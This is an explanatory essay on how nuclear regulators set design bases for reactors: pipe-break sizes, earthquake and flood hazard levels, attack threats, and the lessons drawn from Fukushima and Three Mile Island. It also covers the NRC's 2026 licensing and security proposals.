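In July 2026, the NRC included the new Section 50.46a in its proposed overhaul of reactor licensing. The section would be voluntary, and owners who adopted it could ask to run their reactors at higher power, use fewer accumulators or give their diesel generators more time to start. The NRC expects some of these changes to make plants safer against small breaks, but acknowledges that others, such as higher power, could increase overall risk.

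Together, the changes could add no more than one case of core damage per million reactor-years and one large early release of radioactive material per ten million. If breaks above the transition size happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling would have to work at least nine times out of ten to keep the added core damage within the limit. But on the panel's middle estimates, such breaks are so rare that a plant could lose all its protection against them and still meet the limit. The separate requirement to cope with every break, up to the largest, therefore matters more than the risk limit.

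The NRC also checked whether the panel's estimates were still valid. It reanalyzed four of the original base cases with a newer computer program and found similar or lower frequencies. Operating records since 2005 suggest that large breaks are less likely than records from 1970 to 2004 had implied. The NRC's own specialists and two members of the original panel found no general problem with the estimates.

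These checks are reassuring but not fully independent, because they reuse some of the original cases and experts. The estimates also assume that owners regularly inspect the welds, while the industry is trying to reduce inspections. The NRC says it doesn't know how longer gaps between inspections would affect the frequency of breaks. It would therefore require owners who adopt the rule to keep inspecting a sample of welds in the largest pipes. They would also have to maintain adequate leak detection and show that the estimates apply to their own plant, using up-to-date earthquake data. The panel did not consider the AP1000 or similar newer designs, so applicants for those would have to justify their own transition break size.

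The rule does not appear to be final as of November 2026, although the NRC has finished other parts of its overhaul. These include a rule on licensing hearings published on 3 November, which Campbell describes.

### What the old benchmark still buys

The main reason to keep the largest break as the benchmark is that it provides margin against things nobody has thought of. For example, when the AEC wrote the rule, it did not know that fuel fragments could collect in the swollen part of a rod and add heat there. When the NRC examined the early experiments on fragmentation, it found that the pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K more than made up for the extra heat.

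But margin helps only if an unexpected accident requires more of what the plant already has. More pumping capacity would not have cleared the strainers at Barsebäck, and it would not help after a small break if reactor pressure kept the water out.

Supporters can also argue that the benchmark does not depend on uncertain frequencies. This is partly true, because if designers didn't use an estimate of how often pipes break, an error in that estimate can't leave a plant with too little emergency cooling. But regulators did rely on a judgment about probability when they included pipe breaks and left out failure of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded in 2005 that its traditional approach implicitly involves probability, starting with the choice of accidents. Keeping the benchmark avoids a dispute over numbers that nobody can verify, but it also makes the original judgment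 harder to examine.

Finally, equipment built for the largest break can help in other accidents. The best evidence is the containment at Three Mile Island, which was designed to hold the steam from a large break and also withstood a hydrogen burn. The evidence for other equipment is weaker, since the pumps that mattered most in that accident were the high-pressure ones, which a plant needs mainly for small breaks. The NRC would amend six of its general design criteria to match the new rule, including the one for containments. Letting diesel generators start more slowly would probably reduce protection against other accidents only a little, but letting new plants have weaker containments could reduce it much more.

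## How severe an earthquake, flood or attack must a plant withstand?

The size of a coolant pipe break has an upper limit because the pipe has a fixed size. The severity of earthquakes, floods and attacks has no such limit, or none low enough for a designer to use. A regulator has to choose how severe an event of each kind the plant must withstand, and accept that a worse one could happen.

These levels matter because an earthquake or flood affects the whole site at once. The NRC acknowledges that one external event could defeat every measure for preventing or limiting an accident. The single-failure criterion gives little protection against such an event.

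### From the worst on record to a yearly frequency

The older method starts from the historical record. Under Appendix A to Part 100, the NRC's siting rule, an analyst lists the known earthquakes around a site and links each one to a fault or to a region of similar geology. The analyst then assumes that the largest could happen again at the point on its fault, or in its region, closest to the plant, and calculates how hard the ground would shake. Engineers traditionally treated floods similarly, starting from the worst on record and adding a margin.

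This method needs no probabilities, and a reviewer can check it easily, but historical records are short. If a flood happens on average once in 10,000 years, 300 years of records have only a 3% chance of including it. The method also gives different sites different levels of protection. The worst earthquake in 300 years might recur within a century at one site and not for 50,000 years at another, and a regulator using this method can't tell which site is which.

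A *hazard curve* shows how often, on average, a site will experience shaking or flooding above each possible level. For earthquakes, the analyst adds up the contributions of all the faults and regions that could affect the site:

λ(a) = Σ νᵢ × Pᵢ(a)

Here λ(a) is the yearly frequency of shaking stronger than a, νᵢ is the yearly frequency of earthquakes from source i, and Pᵢ(a) is the chance that one of them shakes the site harder than a. Suppose one fault produces a large earthquake every 500 years on average, and one in ten of these would shake the site at more than 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity). A second fault produces one every 2,000 years, and one in five would exceed that level. The combined frequency of shaking above 0.3 g is 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.0003 a year, or about once in 3,300 years. This average interval is called the *return period*, although the events do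 not arrive at regular intervals.

The regulator chooses a frequency, often once in 10,000 years, and the designer reads the corresponding level off the curve. For new plants, NRC guidance also takes account of how quickly the hazard grows beyond that point:

Design shaking = S × 0.6 × R^0.8, but never less than S

S is the shaking with a return period of 10,000 years, and R is the ratio of the 100,000-year shaking to S. If S is 0.20 g and the 100,000-year shaking is 0.50 g, R is 2.5 and the design level rises to about 0.25 g. A plant therefore gets more margin at sites where rarer earthquakes would be much stronger.

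The NRC proposed in July 2026 to delete Appendix A as outdated. Hazard curves also have a weakness, because nobody has 10,000 years of measurements. Their estimates for the rarest events depend on geological evidence and on models that experts dispute. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked the owners of all operating plants to recalculate their earthquake hazard, and a 2021 review found that new scientific knowledge had noticeably changed the estimates at some sites.

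### What "once in 10,000 years" means

A plant that runs for 60 years has this chance of meeting at least one 10,000-year event:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^60 = 0.6%

For 100 independent sites over the same period, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(60 × 100) = 45%

The owner of one site may reasonably consider the event remote, but the regulator of all 100 should be prepared to see one. The 45% is the chance that at least one site experiences such an event, not the chance of an accident, because the plants are supposed to survive events at the design level. But some of those events would exceed that level, and the calculation covers only one type of hazard. If earthquakes, floods and high winds each had their own 10,000-year level, a single site would have about a 1.8% chance of experiencing at least one of them in 60 years.

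Real sites are also not fully independent, because plants on the same coast can face the same tsunami. This makes it less likely that at least one of the 100 plants is hit, but more likely that several are hit together.

### How Fukushima Daiichi got its design tsunami

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above sea level, with seawater pumps at 4 metres. TEPCO changed its estimate of the largest tsunami several times.

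| Year | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Highest level recorded at a nearby port, after an earthquake in Chile in 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Computer models of past earthquakes, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Internal estimate, which TEPCO did not adopt as a design level |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer data |
| 2011 | About 14 m | Level that the water reached around the reactor buildings |

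The 2002 method was more careful than the original one, but it still depended on where large earthquakes had happened before. Records showed no very large earthquake along the stretch of the deep-sea trench off Fukushima, but a government research body concluded in 2002 that one could occur anywhere along the trench. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers tested this possibility by applying a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north to the waters off Fukushima. They calculated that the flood would reach more than 5 metres above the ground around the reactors.

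Appendix A used the same reasoning, since it required analysts to assume that the largest earthquake in a region could occur at the point nearest the plant. TEPCO could therefore have seen the danger without a hazard curve by treating the whole trench as one region, though Japanese experts disagreed about whether that was right.

Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* reports that a 2007 TEPCO study gave a 10% chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more within 50 years. Such a wave would have exceeded the design level of the time. That probability is equivalent to about once in 475 years, roughly 20 times as often as a 10,000-year event.

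TEPCO's managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2008 estimate further. In June 2009, the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura asked a regulatory panel why it had not considered the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in the ninth century. TEPCO presented its high estimate to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), on 7 March 2011. According to an account of a later inquiry, reposted by ICSF (an organisation that supports fishing communities), TEPCO took no precautions while the studies continued, and NISA did not press it to act.

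### One flood, many failures

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Japan's government-appointed Investigation Committee gives its magnitude as 9.0. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically. The shaking damaged the transmission equipment connecting the plant to the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. A backup line from another utility could not supply Unit 1 because the sockets did not match.

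Up to this point, the plant had suffered an initiating event that its designers had planned for. The tsunami peaked at 15:37. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes what the water did:

- It flooded the diesel generators.
- It destroyed the seawater pumps, which carried heat away from the reactors and from equipment that needed cooling.
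- It damaged the electrical wiring, so that power from elsewhere would have been hard to distribute.
- It knocked out the direct-current supply at Units 1, 2 and 4, and with it the instruments and controls that operators needed to find out what was happening. Unit 3 lost its direct current about a day and a half later.

The tsunami also scattered debris across the site, swept away vehicles and left open manholes under the water, which slowed the crews bringing in fire engines and cables. TEPCO's analysis indicates that fuel damage began at Unit 1 at about 18:50, little more than three hours after the wave. Units 2 and 3 kept some cooling for longer, but their fuel was also damaged within three and a half days of the earthquake. Hydrogen exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

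This was a common-cause failure across almost the whole site, although one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working. It didn't depend on the seawater pumps, so it avoided one of the ways the flood disabled the other generators.

### Could TEPCO have known?

The National Diet of Japan's commission called the accident "manmade" and its direct causes foreseeable. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They had also known that one exceeding the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the fuel. NISA knew that TEPCO had prepared nothing to reduce this risk. A few months after the accident, a team from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached the narrower conclusion that the tsunami hazard had been underestimated at several Japanese sites (Los Angeles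 Times, *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say*, 2011).

In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees. It reasoned that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake and reached the site from more directions than the estimate had assumed.

This is a reasonable point about walls, but TEPCO had other options. Watertight doors, or a generator and switchgear on higher ground, would have helped against a wide range of floods and didn't require experts to agree on a height. Another utility had built its Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, nearly 15 metres above the sea. The tsunami there reached about 13 metres, and all three reactors shut down safely.

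The commission's chairman blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. That may explain some of the delay, but the difficulty is not unique to Japan. Experts usually don't agree on a new estimate at first, and an owner who waits for them to agree keeps running a plant designed for the old one. The rules regulators adopted afterwards mostly deal with events beyond the design basis.

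### Letting the consequences set the level

A very small reactor may not need protection against a 10,000-year earthquake if its complete destruction would harm few people. The licensing overhaul the NRC proposed in July 2026 would apply this idea to how sites are chosen.

The test is the *unmitigated dose*, the dose to a person at the site boundary if a severe external event caused widespread failure of the plant's equipment. The analyst may take into account only the natural properties of the radioactive material, such as how readily it melts or becomes airborne. Reactors with an unmitigated dose below 25 rem would be in Tier 1, and those with a higher dose would be in Tier 2. Tier 2 reactors would still have to meet the detailed requirements that the NRC wrote mainly for large water-cooled reactors, such as data on earthquake recurrence, maximum wind speeds and groundwater velocity. Tier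 1 reactors could use the shorter list that now applies to test reactors.

A draft guide, DG-4036, would divide reactors into five siting categories and link them to levels of earthquake design. Equipment whose failure would do more harm would have to withstand rarer events. The radiation dose from an accident also depends on the distance to the site boundary, so a developer could presumably move a reactor into a lower category by buying more land.

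In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the graded approach but found a possible gap. The method comes from the Department of Energy's non-reactor facilities, where the main question is how much of the stored material could escape. A reactor can also produce a surge of power. The draft guide explains how to treat a loss of cooling, but it doesn't make clear whether analysts must assume that the chain reaction grows while the shutdown system fails. The committee warned that in some microreactors this could release much more than a loss of cooling would. If analysts left it out, a reactor could qualify for the lighter tier based on a less severe accident.

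The committee had a smaller concern that people who see a large figure for the unmitigated dose may take it as a forecast, even though it assumes unrealistic conditions. The committee also warned that the breadth and speed of the whole rulemaking could leave contradictions, and advised the NRC's staff to look for them before the rule becomes final.

The same proposal would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The NRC would still prefer sparsely populated sites, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC has not yet developed guidance for those assessments.

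### A threat without a return period

Nobody can draw a useful hazard curve for attacks. Unlike an earthquake, attackers can study a plant's defences, choose the weakest point and bring whatever they need, so past attacks are a poor guide to how often future ones will happen or how large they will be.

For attacks, regulators write a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers a site must be able to repel. The NRC has one for sabotage and one for theft of nuclear material. The public version of the sabotage threat describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die. They may come in several groups from different directions, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an insider. The description also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks.

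The number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bombs that a plant must prepare for are in restricted documents, because attackers who knew how many people a plant had prepared for could bring more. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether plants are required to withstand a strong enough attack. They can at least try to make that judgment for earthquakes when the required level is published.

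The severity of the attack a plant must withstand is limited by what its guards can handle. In 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required plants to defend against a stronger threat, which it described as the largest that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to repel under existing law. The government is responsible for defending against anything larger. A 1967 rule likewise relieves owners of any duty to design against attacks by enemies of the United States.

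Critics object that this reverses the proper order. An engineer estimates the size of a flood before designing a wall to withstand it, but here the level of defense considered acceptable helps determine the threat. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found some support for this objection. The NRC's staff had removed certain weapons from a draft of the threat after the industry objected to them. The GAO considered the process generally logical, but said the changes created the appearance that the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced the threat.

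The NRC answered that its staff had based the changes on their own judgment of the intelligence and of what civilian guards could be expected to do, and that cost had not determined the result. This is partly convincing, because the law limits which weapons private guards may use and no utility can operate military aircraft. The number of guards, however, depends mostly on money. As long as the details stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether cost or the limits on civilian guards decided the result.

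### Aircraft

Soon after the 2001 attacks, in which the attackers used airliners, the campaigners Paul Leventhal and Dan Hirsch urged the NRC to ask for anti-aircraft weapons at nuclear plants. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, recalls in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the agency gave no direct answer. He adds that al Qaeda had considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because it wrongly believed the airspace was protected.

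The NRC left aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat when it revised the rule in 2007. It argued that stopping hijacked aircraft was a job for airport security and the military, and that plants already had measures to limit the damage from fires and explosions. The campaign group Public Citizen challenged the exclusion, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2009. The court ruled that the NRC had made a reasonable choice within its authority, without deciding whether a reactor would survive an aircraft impact.

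### Testing the guards

The NRC has tested plants' defences since 1991 with *force-on-force* exercises, in which a team of mock attackers tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to cause a meltdown. By 1998, it had tested 57 plants. Lyman reports that the attackers succeeded at 27 of them, or 47%, although the owners had strengthened security in advance. In recent years, the share of plants that fail each year has fallen to about 5% to 10%, but this only measures how well guards do against the attackers chosen for the exercise.

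In April 2026, the commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will then lead the exercises while the NRC observes. Lyman considers the change legally dubious because Congress required NRC-run exercises by law in 2005, and he argues that owners will be able to make the tests easier.

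### The 2026 security proposal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would keep the design basis threat but change what guards must prevent. Guards must now prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, an owner could choose instead to prevent a release that exceeds the dose reference values, 25 rem for most reactors.

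The owner would look for *achievable target sets*, combinations of equipment that the assumed attackers could disable and whose loss would lead to such a release. If there were none, even with no guards, alarms or operator action, the plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rule. The exemption would reward designers who make a reactor hard to sabotage, and could suit a small reactor with little radioactive material.

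Other changes would affect existing plants too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each owner work out how many the site needs. Owners could rely partly on the police, or entirely on them with the NRC's prior approval. Each guard would have to take part in a full exercise every three years instead of every year. The NRC argues that fixed numbers don't account for differences between sites or improvements in technology, and that owners would still have to show that they can defeat the design basis threat. It expects savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of them for the industry. The range depends on how it discounts future costs.

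In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman objects that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than Three Mile Island. The highest dose from that accident was far below the proposed limit of 25 rem, so saboteurs could melt a core without exceeding the limit if the containment held. The NRC replies that existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage, but the proposal would also allow other ways of meeting it.

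Lyman also doubts that local police could replace trained guards, because police have other duties, might arrive late and lack the training to fight a well-armed group. This objection is strongest for large reactors, where attackers might need little time to do serious damage. It is weaker for a design that would take many hours to overheat, if police could retake the site and operators could restore cooling in that time. He does welcome one part of the proposal, a requirement for stronger protection against the theft of more highly enriched fuel.

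## What lies beyond the design basis, and what is required there?

A design basis analysis assumes one initiating event, one further failure, and operators who don't interfere with working safety equipment. Most events beyond the design basis break at least one of these assumptions:

- Several components fail independently. One emergency pump doesn't start, for example, and a valve in the other pump's line sticks.
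- A common-cause failure occurs, as in the flood at Fukushima.
- Operators turn off working equipment because they have misunderstood what the plant is doing.
- The plant loses both the grid and its emergency generators (a station blackout).
- A routine upset occurs and the control rods fail to drop. Engineers call this an *anticipated transient without scram*, a scram being a rapid shutdown.

Any of these can lead to a *severe accident*, in which the core is substantially damaged. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) acknowledges that severe accidents are the main source of risk to the public from radioactive releases in plant accidents. This is partly a sign of success, because when plants withstand design basis accidents well, most of the remaining risk comes from other accidents. But it also means the strictest rules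 cover the accidents that contribute least to that risk.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. This was an anticipated occurrence, and the reactor shut down automatically. The emergency feedwater pumps started, but someone had left valves closed in both their lines, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve on top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

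The plant now had a small loss-of-coolant accident. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says that about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, over a third of what the system held. That is an average of about 320 gallons a minute. The high-pressure emergency pumps came on automatically and could deliver 1,000 gallons a minute.

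The operators didn't know about the leak, because the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level gauge rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without a cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure. About five minutes into the accident, they began cutting back the emergency cooling, eventually to less than 100 gallons a minute.

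According to Physics Today, the operators should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady temperature that the reactor was leaking. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until they closed a second valve behind it.

By then much of the core was above the water. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* estimates that the cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods and that 44% to 63% of the zirconium oxidised. The design basis limit on hydrogen allows for only 1%. Engineers who later examined the reactor found that about half the core had melted.

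The accident broke a different design basis assumption at almost every step.

| What happened | What analysts or regulators had assumed |
|---|---|
| A small leak led to a core melt | A plant that can survive the largest break can survive smaller ones |
| Closed valves blocked both emergency feedwater lines | Only one component fails in addition to the initiating event |
| Operators cut back the emergency cooling | Operators leave automatic safety systems running |
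| Hydrogen burned in the containment within ten hours | Hydrogen does not reach a significant level for weeks |
| The containment did not seal itself for nearly four hours | A loss of coolant quickly raises the pressure enough to seal it |

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the emergency cooling would have prevented core damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not interfered with the pumps. A leak of this size was within the design basis, but the NRC had concentrated on large breaks and paid too little attention to small ones.

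There had been warnings. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also interfered with the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident did no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned in a memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants how their operators should respond. The Commission also calculated from the *Reactor Safety Study* that an accident like this should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

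The containment did much better than the core. The hydrogen burn raised its pressure by 28 pounds per square inch, well below the building's design pressure. The Kemeny Commission accounted for roughly 22 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor's coolant system, the containment and the auxiliary building, and estimated that 13 to 17 curies reached the environment, less than a millionth of that amount. The release was this small partly because most of the iodine stayed in the water. Noble gases don't dissolve as readily, and at least 2.4 million curies of them escaped, mostly through pipes that carried coolant out of the containment to the auxiliary building.

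The designers had sized the containment building only for steam, so its margin against the hydrogen burn was unintended. A reactor with a much smaller containment might not have had that margin.

### A separate rule for each discovery

The NRC required about 120 changes per plant after the Three Mile Island accident. Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011), in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, recount that an NRC-commissioned inquiry also recommended expanding the list of design basis accidents. The agency left the list unchanged and wrote separate rules for particular problems.

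The reason was partly legal. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public whatever it costs, but it may weigh costs against benefits when ordering safety enhancements beyond that level. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, traces this distinction to the Atomic Energy Act and a 1987 court ruling. The NRC generally equated adequate protection with the design basis, so requirements beyond it usually had to bring a substantial safety benefit at a justifiable cost. This favoured cheaper equipment and less demanding analysis.

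Failure to shut down was the first of these problems to worry regulators. The AEC began asking about it in the early 1970s, but there was still no rule in February 1983, when the circuit breakers that should have released the control rods at Salem, in New Jersey, failed to open automatically twice in four days. Operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC issued a rule, Section 50.62, in 1984. It requires pressurised-water reactors to have separate equipment that trips the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater. Boiling-water reactors need a second way to insert the rods, an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a system that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons. All this equipment must be reliable, but it does not have to meet the full standards for safety-related equipment, because the plant needs it only if a highly redundant shutdown system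 has already failed.

Section 50.63, on station blackout, followed in 1988, after risk studies and experience with unreliable diesel generators had raised concern about a total loss of alternating current. Each plant must be able to cool its core and keep its containment intact for a set time without that power. The time depends on how many generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the grid fails and how soon grid power is likely to return. It was between four and eight hours for every operating plant. The equipment used for this is exempt from the NRC's strictest quality assurance rules. The guidance covers blackouts caused by wind and snow but not those caused by earthquakes and floods, which together disabled the power lines and the generators at Fukushima.

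Three Mile Island led the NRC to strengthen Section 50.44, on hydrogen. The requirements depend on the containment:

- Boiling-water reactors with small containments (the Mark I and Mark II designs) must fill them with nitrogen, so that hydrogen has too little oxygen to burn.
- Reactors with medium-sized containments must have igniters, which burn the hydrogen before much of it can build up.
- Large, dry containments like the one at Three Mile Island need neither, because they can withstand the burn.

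Designers must assume that about three-quarters of the fuel cladding reacts, far more than the design basis limit. But the rule deals with only one consequence of a damaged core, so a plant can meet it without showing that its containment would survive all the others. The rule also didn't ensure that igniters, which need electricity, would work in a long blackout. Owners later voluntarily added backup power for one of the two sets of igniters, but this backup doesn't have to meet safety-related standards.

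After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for fires or explosions that destroy large areas of the site. Owners had to plan how to keep cooling the core and the spent fuel without relying on the plant's own power distribution. They store the equipment more than 91 metres from whatever the fire or explosion might damage. The NRC decided that adequate protection required the change, so it did not have to justify the cost. But it set no specific quality standards. The guidance called for only enough equipment to help one reactor and did not require protection from earthquakes or floods.

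Some measures were voluntary. Risk studies showed that Mark I containments, which have about a sixth of the volume of large, dry containments, were relatively likely to fail after core damage. In 1989, the NRC encouraged the plants' owners to install strong vents that could release pressure from the containment. All of them did, but the designs varied, and some vents relied on valves that needed alternating current. The Fukushima reactors with Mark I containments had similar vents, which the operators struggled to open without power.

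### The 1985 severe accident policy

In 1980, the NRC gave notice that it might write general design rules for severe accidents. It withdrew the notice in 1985, when it issued its policy statement. It concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" after the changes that followed Three Mile Island, and that it had no reason to impose further general rules on them unless new information emerged.

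The NRC had a good technical argument for this. Detailed risk assessments had found different weaknesses at each plant, which owners could usually correct with cheap changes to equipment or procedures. A general rule might have made every owner pay for a problem that only a few plants had, so the NRC planned to examine the plants one by one. However, the policy's stated aims also included avoiding delays to plants under construction and closing the issue "for now".

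The weakness was the NRC's follow-up. It asked owners to search for vulnerabilities, first to failures inside the plant and from 1991 to earthquakes, fires, winds and floods, but did not make the searches a regulatory requirement. Miller and colleagues report that the NRC did not try to verify the results of the later searches, and that owners did not have to tell it whether they had completed the improvements they proposed. Guidelines for managing a severe accident were also voluntary.

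The policy was stricter for new designs. An applicant had to complete a probabilistic risk assessment, resolve the safety issues the NRC had already identified, and give special attention to the reliability of decay heat removal and electrical power. The policy later became part of the licensing rules, which require applicants to describe how their designs prevent and limit severe accidents.

### The task force and its "patchwork"

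After Fukushima, a team of NRC staff led by Charles Miller reviewed American rules. The team thought a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and saw no imminent risk in letting plants keep running. But it called the rules a "patchwork", because the NRC had added requirements one at a time as problems arose and had given some much less attention than others. Inspectors looked less closely at requirements beyond the design basis. They hardly looked at voluntary measures, because they had no rule to check those against.

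The task force's first recommendation was to bring these requirements together in a new category, the *extended design basis*. The category would have had its own section of the regulations, with suitable quality standards and a procedure for approving changes. Risk assessment would have helped decide which events belonged in it and which in the design basis. The category would not have created any requirements by itself, and it could have relaxed some existing ones. The task force suggested that pipe breaks above the transition break size would fit there.

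NRC staff later proposed a similar "design-basis extension" category, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The response to Fukushima Daiichi in the United States*. At least one NRC commissioner saw merit in it, but the Commission never created the category. In EcoWatch's *Fukushima Should Have Served as Wake-Up Call for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), Edwin Lyman blames pressure from the industry and its supporters in Congress for the loss of several of the task force's recommendations.

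### What the 2019 rule adopted and left out

The NRC acted faster on equipment. In March 2012, it ordered every plant to prepare for an indefinite loss of its installed alternating current supply and to install reliable water-level gauges in its spent fuel pools. Owners bought portable generators, pumps and hoses, known as FLEX equipment, and arranged for more to be brought from off site.

The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned these orders into a permanent rule, Section 50.155, which also included the earlier requirements for large fires and explosions. Owners must be able to keep the core and spent fuel cool and the containment working at every reactor on a site at once. They must plan for a site that has lost all alternating current and its normal access to the sea, river or other heat sink. Most plants had already complied with the orders, so the NRC estimated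 that the rule would add only about $110,000 in costs per site.

The dispute was about how well owners must protect the equipment. Owners were recalculating their earthquake and flood hazards while they bought the equipment, and the staff's draft rule required protection against the new estimates. The commissioners removed this requirement in January 2019 by a vote of three to two, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires only reasonable protection against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis.

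The equipment is meant for floods worse than the design basis, but the rule lets owners store it where such a flood would destroy it. Commissioner Jeff Baran, who voted against the rule, wrote to senators that the NRC had made "a complete U-turn" after the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the protection necessary. The majority also dropped proposed requirements for drills, staffing and communications. Stephen Burns, the other dissenter, said the change would significantly weaken the agency's most lasting response to Fukushima.

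The majority argued that the Commission's earlier instructions to its staff could not by themselves impose duties on owners, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The NRC also said it would keep reviewing the new hazard estimates plant by plant, outside the rule, and could order changes where needed. Baran replied that these reviews were never meant to replace a general requirement.

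The dissent is more convincing for floods than for earthquakes. The task force had found that equipment usually survives shaking about twice as strong as its design level, so equipment protected to the old earthquake level may well survive a stronger earthquake. But flooding has a cliff-edge effect. Units 5 and 6 at Fukushima stood on higher ground and had only about a metre of water around them, yet they lost almost all their emergency generators. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, under the new estimates about two-thirds of American plants face hazards, including higher floods, beyond those they were originally designed to handle.

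### Design extension conditions

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, took an approach much like the task force's. Its standard for reactor design, adopted in 2012 and revised in 2016, defines *design extension conditions* as accident conditions outside the design basis accidents that the designer must still consider. The designer must use realistic methods to do so and keep any radioactive release within acceptable limits.

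The conditions are of two kinds. In the first, several failures occur but the fuel is not significantly damaged. A station blackout or a failure to shut down the reactor can be of this kind if the plant has equipment to cope with it. In the second, the core melts and the containment has to hold the radioactive material it releases.

The designer chooses the conditions using engineering judgment, standard accident analysis and probabilistic risk assessment. To show compliance, the analyst calculates how the plant would respond from realistic starting conditions, and need not assume an additional single failure. The analyst must show that the plant prevents a core melt in the first kind of condition, and that in the second the containment holds well enough to keep any protective measures for the public, such as evacuation, limited in area and duration. The equipment for these conditions must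 also be independent, as far as practicable, of the equipment used in more frequent accidents.

This analysis is no more pessimistic than the American rules on blackout or failure to shut down. The main difference is that the designer must search for such conditions from the start, whereas the NRC wrote its rules for existing plants after a particular accident or concern. The difference is smaller for new American designs, because applicants must assess severe accidents.

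### Practical elimination

The IAEA also requires designers to "practically eliminate" conditions that could lead to an early or a large release. An *early release* is one that would require measures such as evacuation but leave too little time for them to work fully. A *large release* is one for which measures limited in area and duration would not be enough. A condition counts as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if the designer can show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

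To show this, the designer first lists the ways such a release could happen. They include a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, a hydrogen explosion that breaks the containment, molten fuel that bursts out of the vessel at high pressure, a severe accident whose release bypasses the containment, and fuel melting in a storage pool. The designer then makes a separate case for each. Filling the containment with nitrogen can make a hydrogen explosion physically impossible as long as no air gets in. For molten fuel at high pressure, the EPR has extra valves that lower the reactor's pressure before the vessel fails, and a chamber where the molten fuel can spread out and cool.

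The reactor vessel is harder, because no containment now in use is designed for its sudden rupture. The designer has to rely on good steel, manufacture and inspection, as American regulators did in the 1960s. The IAEA's approach adds a documented case that a regulator can examine and reject. A low calculated probability can support the case but isn't enough on its own. "Extremely unlikely" and "a high level of confidence" are matters of judgment, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same design.

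### Does the label lead to neglect?

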